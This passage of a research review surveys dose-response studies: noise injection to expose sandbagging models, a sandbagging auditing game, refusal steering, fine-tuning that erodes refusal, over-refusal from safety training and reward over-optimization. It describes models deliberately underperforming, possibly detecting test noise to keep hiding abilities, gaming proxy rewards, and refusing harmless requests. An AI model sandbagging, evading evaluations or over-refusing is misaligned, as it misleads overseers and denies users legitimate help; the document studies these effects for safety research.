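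Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found that it can, sometimes by a lot. They made models sandbag through a prompt or through fine-tuning, then added Gaussian noise to the weights. Their sweep is much finer than any of the safety sweeps, with σ rising from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and five random seeds. That comes to 500 noisy copies of a model. They summarize the result as an improvement ratio,

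$$R = \frac{\text{highest accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

A peak appears if noise disrupts the sandbagging before it destroys the model's ability. The next table gives an invented example on a test with four answer choices. The model gets 80% right when it tries, 10% when it sandbags, and 25% when it has lost its ability and guesses.

| Dose | Still sandbags (%) | Ability intact (%) | Sandbagger's accuracy (%) | Honest model's accuracy (%) |
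|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 95 | 44 | 77 |
| 2 | 10 | 70 | 58 | 64 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The sandbagger's score peaks at dose 2, while the honest model's score only falls. At the peak, the sandbagger scores 58%, below its true ability of 80%, because noise has already damaged some of that ability, so the peak score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

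It matters whether noise disrupts the sandbagging or the ability first. If it destroyed the ability first, the score would rise from 10% to 25% and stay there. The improvement ratio would be 2.5, even though the model was only guessing. A high ratio is therefore evidence of hidden ability only if the best score is clearly above chance. Sandbagging may well usually fail first, since the model has to work out the answer and then avoid giving it, but a rise in the score alone doesn't establish that mechanism.

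In this case, honest performance follows the inverted U. The noisy model isn't safer to use and may reveal more dangerous knowledge than the original, but it gives testers a more accurate picture of the original's abilities.

### Taking the best of 500 copies

The improvement ratio is biased upward because the highest of many noisy scores is usually above the true average. Suppose an honest model's accuracy is 60% and noise has no real effect, but scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the copies vary independently, the expected ratio still grows with the number of copies.

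| Noisy copies | Expected best accuracy (%) | Improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 1.08 |
| 500 | 66.1 | 1.10 |

Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their honest models also had ratios above 1, up to 1.143, and the maximum kept rising with more seeds. The ratio therefore depends partly on how many seeds were tried. Copies with heavy noise have little chance of scoring highest, so the effective number of copies is below 500, but the bias remains.

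Dividing by the original score makes the comparison even less fair. A chance gain of 3 points gives a ratio of 1.05 for a model that originally scored 60%, but 1.30 for one that scored 10%. Sandbagging models have low original scores by design, so the same chance gain gives them higher ratios. A fairer procedure would choose the dose with one set of seeds and measure the gain with another.

Selection may not explain all of the honest models' gains. Slides from the chip company Qualcomm report that noise raised accuracy on grade-school math from 51.4% to 57.1% for Gemma-2B-it (a ratio of 1.11) and from 65.9% to 72.5% for Phi-3-mini (1.10), with margins of error below 1 point. The slides describe averaging predictions over many noise draws, which is not quite the same as scoring one noisy copy. Still, the gains are evidence against treating any improvement under noise as a sign of sandbagging.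 Gains were much smaller on factual questions, so the right cutoff probably depends on the test as well as the model.

### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues set up a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The red team trained these sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. A blue team then had to find the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

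The blue team didn't use noise during the game. Both teams tried it together afterward, calling it fuzzing, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues list it among the methods that showed promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have won the game. This result is much weaker than a successful blind test, a point they make about every method they tried after the game.

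Noise would have difficulty exposing sandbagging under the game's rules, because a sandbagger had to hide only 10 percentage points. If it scored 60% without the password and 70% with it, noise that removed the sandbagging and did no other damage would give an improvement ratio of 1.17. That is only slightly above the 1.143 that Tice and colleagues measured in an honest model.

Fine-tuning worked better than noise. When the blue team fine-tuned the models on a single correct demonstration of the test, every sandbagger recovered its full performance. Some honest models also improved, so false alarms are not unique to noise. Independent evidence on noise is scarce. Taylor and colleagues cite only the paper by Tice and colleagues and a 2025 study by Fabien Roger, who also coauthored the published version of that paper.

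Future models may also detect the noise used to test them. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues added noise while models with 8 to 32 billion parameters read a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been perturbed. The models often identified it with perfect accuracy. Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights instead, where it affects every sentence alike and may be harder to detect. But a model that can detect noise could in principle keep underperforming whenever noise is present, which would shrink or eliminate the peak.

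## Dose sweeps of activation steering

Steering toward refusal has produced both an inverted U and a saturating curve. Two Qwen3 models refused far more harmful requests at moderate steering strengths but almost none at high strengths, while Gemma-2-9B refused nearly everything at high strengths. All three models also refused more harmless requests as the strength rose, so the strength that gives the most refusals is rarely the most useful.

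### How researchers find and add a refusal direction

The refusal direction *r* is usually the difference of means described earlier, the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless prompts. Researchers record the activations at one layer and one token position, usually just before the reply begins. This takes few prompts. Joad and colleagues used 32 of each kind, and refusal rates changed by at most 4 percentage points when they repeated the Gemma experiment with up to 128 harmful prompts.

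Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate direction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* chooses among them with a procedure introduced by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. The procedure removes each candidate from the model's activations and keeps the one whose removal leaves the fewest refusals of harmful requests. The chosen direction must also cause some refusals when added on harmless prompts, and removing it must barely change the model's output on those prompts. It can't come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the words of a refusal. Steering then adds α*r* to the activations at the chosen layer each time the model computes a token.

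A difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets of prompts, including topic and wording. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any such labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,w_j.$$

*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) is the activity of feature *j*, and *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the direction that the feature contributes. The Qwen3 autoencoders have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. The researchers trained them on educational web text, which presumably contains few refusals, and only afterward looked for a feature connected with refusing. They ran a single example through the model, a request for hacking instructions followed by a refusal, and kept the features active on at least five tokens of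 the reply. They tried these one by one and chose the most effective. Steering along that feature means adding α*w*<sub>*j*</sub> instead of α*r*.

The two kinds of direction are related. When Joad and colleagues rebuilt their difference-of-means directions from refusal-related features alone, the results had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals (1 means the same direction). But a single feature is only one component of such a direction, so it may push the model toward refusal less cleanly.

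### The Qwen3 sweep

Researchers at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology steered Qwen3-1.7B at layer 18 and Qwen3-4B at layer 19. They tested both models on 1,526 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests from XSTest, WildGuard and a mixture of other test sets. In every case, refusal of harmful requests rose with steering strength, peaked at about 0.3 to 0.5, and fell to near zero at larger values.

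The paper gives peak refusal rates of 40–77% for the 1.7B model and 90–95% for the 4B model, but the 4B range fits only two of the three collections. On WildGuard, the 4B model refused 54.9% of harmful requests at the strength used for the main results. Refusal of harmless requests also rose, most in the 4B model on XSTest, where it reached about 52%.

The paper concludes that larger models respond more strongly to steering, but two models are weak evidence for this, and the larger one already had a higher refusal rate before steering. On the mixed collection, steering raised the smaller model's refusal rate by 25 points and the larger one's by 17.

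A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", anywhere in the text. Broken text and fluent harmful instructions therefore both count as non-refusals, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between them. The paper attributes the fall to disrupted reasoning, which is plausible, but it reports no measure of coherence. The opposite error is also possible, because a helpful answer containing "I can't recommend this enough" would count as a refusal.

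In a control experiment, steering along a randomly chosen feature nearly eliminated refusal. The 4B model's refusal rate fell from 68.5% to 2.3% on harmful XSTest requests and from 76.0% to 1.2% on the mixed collection. If the random feature was applied at the same strength as the refusal feature, as seems likely, then steering at that strength was enough to stop these models from refusing unless it pushed toward refusal. The peak would then be the point where the specific push toward refusal still outweighs the general damage, much as in the two-effects formula. It would be useful to know what the models wrote under random steering, because gibberish and harmful answers would have different implications for safety.

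### Traits rise and fall while coherence only falls

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors other than refusal, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, public figures and formatting habits. For each behavior, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 gave every reply separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

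Trait scores typically rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Scores for a minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, kept rising with stronger steering. This exception makes sense because a judge can still detect double spacing in incoherent text but can hardly recognize conscientiousness there.

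This is good evidence that a trait can peak while quality is already getting worse. It's weaker evidence about refusal. The scoring treated refusals as missing data, so if a lightly steered model declined to act out an unpleasant trait, that reply simply dropped out of the average. (Some of the 50 behaviors, such as deception, are harmful in themselves, and later experiments examine those with coherence taken into account.)

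The peak also moved with the quality of the vector. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Across the 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the distance separating the positive and negative examples and how well a trait could be steered. A developer therefore can't infer the best coefficient from the vector and has to run the sweep.

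In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to safety. They gave Llama-3.3-70B malicious system prompts that told it to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. Steering recovered much of both traits with little loss of coherence, but for a fixed vector, small changes in layer or coefficient made the results sharply worse. When they steered toward compassion at high coefficients, layer 29 worked best and coherence degraded severely beyond layer 30. A dose-response peak found at one layer therefore may not hold even a few layers away.

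### Refusal curves that saturate

Joad and colleagues found no such fall when they steered Gemma-2-9B along difference-of-means directions. They built eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice and asking for missing information. The next table shows their results averaged over all eleven.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | All requests handled correctly (%) |
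|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.2 | 23.5 | 85.4 |
| 30 | 96.2 | 55.2 | 70.5 |
| 60 | 98.7 | 85.7 | 56.5 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 97.2 | 51.2 |

The directions differ mainly in how quickly they saturate. At strength 60, the direction from crime-related refusals made the model refuse every harmless request, while the one from incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. By strength 100, their effects differed little.

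The table omits strength zero because that baseline is doubtful. Joad and colleagues designed the test so that the refusal rate at strength zero would be 50% for both kinds of request. If that were true for Gemma, steering toward refusal at strength 10 would have halved its refusals of harmless requests, which is hard to believe. Their table for Llama-3-8B lists 44% and 26% at strength zero instead of 50% for both, so Gemma's true baseline may also differ. The rise in correct decisions from 50% to about 85%, which forms the left side of the inverted U, is therefore uncertain. This doesn't affect the decline from strength 10 onward.

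Refusal didn't always saturate in the same study either. Joad and colleagues also steered Llama along averages of ten autoencoder features. Their appendix shows that refusal fell for seven of the eleven directions as strength increased from 1.0 to 1.2, although the main text describes it as rising steadily. Most drops were small, but the three largest were from 97% to 77%, 98% to 86% and 96% to 83%. In those three cases the model still refused at least 95% of harmless requests, so it hadn't stopped producing refusals. The study tested only three closely spaced strengths, so the drops might be the start of a collapse like the one in Qwen3, or something more limited.

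### Why the curves disagree

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and measured refusals of harmless prompts that the models normally answer. Refusal rose almost steadily up to the highest steering strength in Llama and Qwen, and more weakly in Gemma.

| Study | Vector and strengths | Tokens steered | Judge | Shape |
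|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | One autoencoder feature, peak at 0.3–0.5 | All but the first | Phrase list | Rise, then fall to near zero |
| Joad and colleagues (Gemma) | Difference of means, length 1, strengths 10–100 | During generation | WildGuard classifier | Rise, then saturation |
| Son and colleagues | Difference of means, length 1, strengths up to 20 | Prompt only | Phrase list | Mostly steady rise |
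| Bas and Novak | Difference of means, strengths 1–20 | During generation | GPT-4.1 scores | Rise, then fall |

The strengths are not on a common scale. With a vector of length 1, a strength of 20 moves an activation by 20 units, however large the activation is. With a raw difference-of-means vector, it moves the activation by 20 times the distance between the two averages. Herbster and colleagues use that distance as their unit, so a strength of 1 equals the shift from the average dishonest activation to the average honest one. If Bas and Novak left their vectors at the original length, as their description suggests, their sweep went up to about 20 times that distance, and the collapse in coherence is unsurprising.

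The saturating sweeps may have stopped too early, but that can explain only part of the disagreement. Gemma reached a strength at which it refused nearly all requests, harmless and harmful, while Qwen3-4B never refused more than about 52% of harmless XSTest requests at any strength. Stretching or shifting the strength axis can't turn one pattern into the other, because it doesn't change which pairs of refusal rates a model reaches. Gemma came to refuse nearly everything before it broke down, whereas Qwen3 either broke down first or kept refusing in words that weren't on the phrase list.

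The random controls suggest that the Qwen3 models were closer to breaking down than the models Joad and colleagues tested. Steering with a random feature nearly eliminated the Qwen3 models' refusals, while random features changed refusal much less in Joad and colleagues' experiments. The difference could come from the models themselves, from using a single feature, which has to be pushed harder to have the same effect, or from adding the vector to nearly every token.

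The judges differ as well. Joad and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on replies to XSTest prompts. Where the human annotators agreed, the WildGuard classifier matched them on 96.3% of replies and phrase matching on 90.0%. The classifier also tends to count requests for clarification as refusals, including a reply that asked for more details before recommending a restaurant. This could keep its refusal rate high when a steered model becomes confused. A phrase list would miss many such replies. But phrase matching alone doesn't cause a fall, because Son and colleagues used it too and their curves kept rising. (They steered only the prompt, which may be gentler on the text the model goes on to write.)

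We can't tell from the published results how much each difference matters, because no two of these experiments differ in only one respect. It is also unknown whether Gemma's refusals would collapse above strength 100, and whether heavily steered Qwen3 models answer harmful requests or produce incoherent text. Normalization, as discussed earlier, should make a very heavily steered model respond in the same way to every prompt, but that response could be an endless apology or a row of dashes. Researchers could test this by steering one model with both kinds of vector, scaled to the same length, and increasing the strength until the text becomes incoherent, with separate labels for refusals, answers and incoherent replies.

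### The most useful strength is below the refusal peak

Refusing a harmless request is also an error, so a sensible score has to include both kinds. Let *R* be the refusal rate on harmful requests and *O* the rate on harmless ones. If *w* is the weight of a point of *R* relative to a point of *O*, the value of steering at strength α is

$$U(\alpha) = w\,R(\alpha) - O(\alpha).$$

The slope of *R* is zero at its peak, so the slope of *U* there is −*O*′(α). If over-refusal is still rising at that point, *U* is falling, and a slightly lower strength would be better. This holds for any *w*, although a larger *w* moves the best strength closer to the peak. The same reasoning applies to a curve that saturates. Between strengths 10 and 30, for example, Gemma's refusal of harmful requests rose by 2 points and its refusal of harmless ones by about 32.

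The Qwen3 results show how much this can matter. The next table compares the unsteered models with the same models steered at the strengths the paper recommends, around the refusal peak. All figures are percentages. The last column is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused.

| Model and collection | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Combined score |
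|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, XSTest | 68.5 → 95.0 | 3.2 → 51.6 | 82.7 → 71.7 |
| 4B, WildGuard | 40.5 → 54.9 | 4.4 → 30.7 | 68.1 → 62.1 |
| 4B, mixed | 76.0 → 93.0 | 0.8 → 28.5 | 87.6 → 82.3 |
| 1.7B, XSTest | 59.5 → 76.0 | 4.4 → 9.6 | 77.6 → 83.2 |
| 1.7B, WildGuard | 26.3 → 40.1 | 4.3 → 18.3 | 61.0 → 60.9 |
| 1.7B, mixed | 41.7 → 66.7 | 0.9 → 10.6 | 70.4 → 78.1 |

The 4B model, which has the more impressive refusal peak, scores worse with steering than without it on all three collections. With equal weights, its best steering strength is below the recommended range and may be zero. The 1.7B model improves on two collections and shows no net change on the third. XSTest is a hard test because its harmless requests are written to sound dangerous, but the steered 4B model also refused 28.5% of the harmless requests in the mixed collection, which are ordinary instructions.

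Correct and wrong refusals need not be weighted equally. On XSTest, steering the 4B model raises correct refusals by 26.5 points and wrong ones by 48.4 points, so it is a net benefit only if *w*, the weight of a correct refusal relative to a wrong one, is above 1.83. The weight depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of requests, there are 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, so answering a harmful request would have to be about 180 times as bad as refusing a harmless one for steering to be worthwhile. For the 1.7B model, the figure is about 31. A developer worried about bioweapons might accept either ratio, but someone running a homework helper probably wouldn't.

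Counting refusals of harmless requests can miss most of the damage from steering, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a plain refusal vector to three models and tested them with seven kinds of jailbreak. The defense succeeded against 99% to 100% of the attacks, up from 48% for unsteered Llama-3.1-8B, 21% for Qwen2.5-7B and 25% for Gemma-2-9B. But Llama then answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless requests and Gemma only 6%. Qwen still answered 72%, but its score on grade-school math fell from 96% to 1%.

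Herbster and colleagues deal with this by considering only settings that keep at least 90% of the coherence the model has under a benign system prompt, then choosing the one with the highest trait score. For refusal, a developer would also need a limit on over-refusal. Gemma at strength 10 still refused between 20% and 29% of harmless requests, depending on the direction, so no strength in that sweep would meet a 10% limit. Sheng and colleagues' own method instead adjusts the steering to each prompt. With it, Llama kept most of the protection and still answered 91% of the harmless XSTest requests.

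## Checkpoint studies of fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, refusal of harmful requests usually stays flat or falls early and then levels off. One small model trained on its own answers became safer at first but ended up slightly less safe than it began. The best-measured rise and fall is in answer quality, not refusal, and comes from training against an imperfect score.

### Why a training step is an unusual dose

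Unlike steering along a fixed vector, training can change direction at every step. Each step moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the current batch of examples, starting from wherever the previous step left them. In its simplest form,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t(\theta_t),$$

where θ stands for the weights, *g* is the gradient of the error on batch *t*, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The gradient depends on the data. The random seed affects the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA add-on. The hundredth step of one run therefore need not resemble the hundredth step of another.

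Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, measured how much the direction of the weight changes depends on the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 25 steps on two datasets with the same 100 harmless answers but differently worded instructions. The resulting changes to one group of attention weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.62. Changes from training on harmful data had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with those from either harmless dataset.

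Fine-tuning on similar data for a similar number of steps can give very different results. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model for 200 steps on Alpaca, a popular dataset of general instructions and answers. The model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, depending on the seed. Wang and colleagues trained it for 300 steps on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and its replies to AdvBench requests averaged 1.13 on a five-point harm scale where 1 is a clear refusal. The groups' different scoring methods can hardly explain such a gap. Cao, Lyu and colleagues also used twice the learning rate and a larger LoRA adapter.

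Successive checkpoints aren't independent measurements. The model at step 100 includes every update made by step 50, so a run that drifts toward compliance by chance will probably still be more compliant at the next checkpoint. Estimating this chance variation requires several complete runs with different seeds.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues provide the broadest set of trajectories. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested each of the 40 runs at steps 25, 50, 100 and 200. In 22 runs, compliance with harmful requests ended at least 10 percentage points higher than it began. The table below gives the median rise at each checkpoint. Its second column is calculated from their learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the size of each update toward zero by the end of the run.

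| Step | Share of total learning rate used (%) | Rise in the 22 weakened runs (points) | Rise in the other 18 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 18 | 0 |
| 100 | 81 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 22 | 0 |

Safety in the weakened runs fell quickly and then leveled off. Smaller steps don't explain all of the leveling, because compliance rose by 9 points as the share of learning rate used went from 22% to 45%, but by only 2 points as it went from 45% to 81%.

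These medians could hide a few peaks. The researchers grouped the runs by where they ended, so a run that became safer and then returned to its starting point would be among the 18 flat ones. Most of the models had little room to improve, since seven of the eight originally complied with at most 7.3% of harmful requests. Ministral-8B had more room, at 24.3%, but its six runs on math and medical questions, over three seeds, ended between 21.9% and 28.1%, which is no sign of a gain by the end of training.

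The type of data affected refusal more than its harmlessness did. Among the seven models that aren't mixtures of experts, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, and Dolly, another set of general instructions, did so in 18 of 21. Grade-school math weakened refusal in only one of the seven models, and medical exam questions weakened it in none. Results also varied between seeds, by a median of 5 points and as many as 26, which becomes a problem when a developer deploys just one of the runs.

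Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model's activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifiers still worked in every version at the end of the request. At the last token before the reply, however, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 0.50 of its original size after 25 steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise in 15 of the 22 weakened runs, so a developer who tests only refusals may notice the change late.

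Two other studies followed training on harmless data, with different results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reported a decline in safety with no peak: standard fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised attack success from 7% to 41% as the model's internal refusal directions drifted steadily from their original positions. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on cleaned Alpaca and found an almost flat curve, ending at 4% attack success. A second dataset, which they designed to weaken refusals without harmful content, produced a lasting decline. At step 1,000, 94% of replies to harmful requests lacked a refusal phrase, although the average harm score was a more moderate 2.47 out of 5.

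In some of their shorter experiments, safety dipped instead, as harmful compliance rose early and then largely fell back by step 300. This is the reverse of an inverted U, and testing only the final checkpoint would miss most of it.

### Training a model on its own answers

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca (14,624 examples each). They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and repeated every run with five seeds. They saved a checkpoint after each epoch and measured the share of 440 unsafe SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled.

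With the original Dolly and Alpaca answers, the share of requests fulfilled was well above its starting value in all four combinations of model and dataset, and it then rose further or stayed at the higher level. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A single run could therefore show a change of several percentage points between epochs that would go the other way with another seed.

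The researchers then kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had written. Training on these did much less damage. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer than the original after one epoch but ended up slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues show this gain in a graph but do not state its size. The result is an inverted U in average safety over five runs, but it comes from one small model and appeared with only one of the two question sets. With the Alpaca questions, they report that the model's own answers did less damage than the original answers but produced no early gain.

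There is a mathematical reason to expect little change at first. If a model draws answers *y* to a question *x* at random from its own distribution *p*, the average training gradient on those answers is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

So the first updates have no systematic direction. A finite set of answers still pulls the weights somewhat, and repeated passes strengthen the pull. This could explain why the changes were small, but not why the first one was an improvement. If the answers were sampled with less randomness than the model's full distribution, training would also strengthen responses the model already preferred, possibly including refusals.

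The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to their base versions. If the researchers used those, there was little safety training to lose, and the result may not carry over to a chat model. The checkpoints are also too far apart to locate the true peak, which could lie anywhere in the first two epochs. The first checkpoint came after 14,624 examples, whereas in the weakened runs of Cao and colleagues, 18 of the 22 points of change had occurred after 400 examples, at ten times the learning rate.

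Earlier studies found different effects from additional epochs. Fraser and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs, and Lyu and colleagues, who found that it generally rose. In Fraser and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4o-mini was an exception because fine-tuning on the same datasets made it safer. They attribute this to safeguards in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service kept only the checkpoints from epochs 3, 4 and 5, so the early part of the curve is missing.

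Training a model on its own answers can make it less safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models to imitate the responses they would give if the prompt contained an extra harmless phrase. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the original models handled safely. Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. The extra phrase makes the imitated distribution differ from the model's own, so the gradient no longer averages to zero, and each round starts from the previous round's result. Randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect. The 97% and 94% figures come from the epoch with the most harmful behavior, so they don't show whether safety later recovered.

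### Over-refusal during safety training

Safety training usually makes refusal rise and then level off, and over-refusal rises with it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked three models as they trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that sounded toxic rose together throughout training. The two larger models eventually gave safe responses to more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they refused more than 20% of the harmless ones.

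Over-refusal began before it was visible in the replies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. This is one prompt in one model, but the average refusal probability over 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply. The paper attributes the problem to similar gradients, because a training step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for any prompt with a similar gradient. Gradients for toxic and toxic-sounding prompts remained highly similar, so further training of the same kind couldn't separate them. An additional training stage designed to separate them raised the same model's share of safe responses from 72% to 81% and the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts it answered from 72% to 83%.

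Training on jailbreaks can greatly increase over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two Llama models on the jailbreaks that most often succeeded against them, paired with safe replies. In a second version, they alternated these examples with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. All figures in the next table are percentages.

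| Model and training data | Successful jailbreaks | Refused jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refused plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no further training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no further training | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Jailbreaks only | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |

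Training the 8B model on the same number of ordinary prompts raised its refusal of jailbreak-like harmless prompts to only 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak data. If stopping a jailbreak and answering a jailbreak-like harmless prompt count equally, the 8B model's combined score falls from 83% to 57% after training on jailbreaks alone and to 73% after training on the mixture. But Gupta and colleagues report only one checkpoint per run, so this score may have peaked earlier in training or never risen.

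Too much safety training can also reduce safety. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) uses a safety-trained teacher model to train another model. When the teacher had trained for five epochs instead of two, the safety score on BeaverTails dropped from 77.76% to 55.69%. This drop is compatible with a peak, but two training lengths are too few to locate one.

### Reward over-optimization

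Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Because the predictions are imperfect, a model optimized hard enough against them can earn high scores with poor answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality rises and then falls during this optimization, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, and scored the answers with the gold model.

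They used two methods. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, training makes answers that the proxy scores highly more likely. The dose is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

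Here π₀ is the original model and π the optimized one. For best-of-*n*, KL is simply log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The fitted gold rewards, relative to the original model's, are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - bd), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d).$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Setting the first derivative to zero gives

$$a - 2bd = 0, \qquad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

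If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5 and returns to zero at *d* = 5. In practice, the peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers and the return to zero to choosing among roughly 200 billion, so best-of-*n* would almost never lose the whole gain with these values. (One figure caption in the paper gives *a*/2*b* as the maximum reward, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

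For reinforcement learning, the derivative is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The reward returns to zero at *e*<sup>*a*/*b*</sup>, which is always *e* ≈ 2.72 times the distance at which it peaks. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the reward peaks at 1.36 when *d* ≈ 2.72 and returns to zero at *d* ≈ 7.39. The formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small changes.

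The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, which is an unusually strong test. The averages are much smoother than the individual cases. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, but the gold model scored that answer far lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

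Simple random errors in the proxy would slow the gain in gold reward but, under standard assumptions, wouldn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the proxy's unreliable scores on answers unlike any in its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, which is consistent with this explanation. In their reinforcement learning runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* was nearly proportional to steps, and gold reward also rose and then fell over the checkpoints. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar gain, so this measure of dose isn't comparable across methods.

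*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline.

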